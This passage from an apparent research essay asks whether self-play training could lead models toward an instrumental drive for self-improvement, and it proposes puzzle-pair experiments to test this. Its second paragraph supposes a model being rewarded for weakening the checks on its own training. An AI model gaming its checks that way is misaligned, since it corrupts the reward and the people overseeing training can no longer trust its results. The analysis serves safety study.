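More training does not necessarily move a system toward a general drive, though. When self-guided self-play ran without the guide, more training led to more padding. Pu and colleagues found that even a stable system reaches a ceiling because the proposer can invent only a limited number of new problems. Model size matters more to Omohundro's argument than the amount of training, since a model must understand how a change to itself would help before it can seek that change as a means to an end. If this argument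 is right, a capable planner could develop this tendency even if small AZR models never do.

Giving the model more control over its training could matter more than size or duration. Zhao and colleagues suggest that future systems might draw feedback from the web or the physical world, and that the model might learn how to define the process that turns its proposals into checked problems. If a model could look for teaching material, change the checks or choose how long to practise, and were rewarded for later success, training could directly reinforce actions that made it more capable. Training could also reinforce weakening the checks, if that were an easier way to earn reward.

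There are arguments both ways on whether a proposer represents its own improvement at all. To do well under AZR's reward, it needs at most a sense of what it can solve now. SOAR and CompassPlay reward questions that change the solver in useful ways, so a proposer that could predict those changes would have an advantage. But it could also do well by writing more of the kinds of question that earned reward before.

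Researchers could test this with pairs of puzzles that have the same solve rate, but where training on only one of them helps with other problems. They could ask a proposer which puzzle would be better practice, or check whether its internal activations distinguish the two. If either method worked on unfamiliar types of puzzle, that would suggest the model represents how much a puzzle teaches as well as how hard it is. It would not show that the model wants to learn, since a teacher can predict which exercise will help a student without caring whether the student improves. A model that could not tell the puzzles apart might still prefer hard problems, but it could not reliably become more capable by choosing what to practise.
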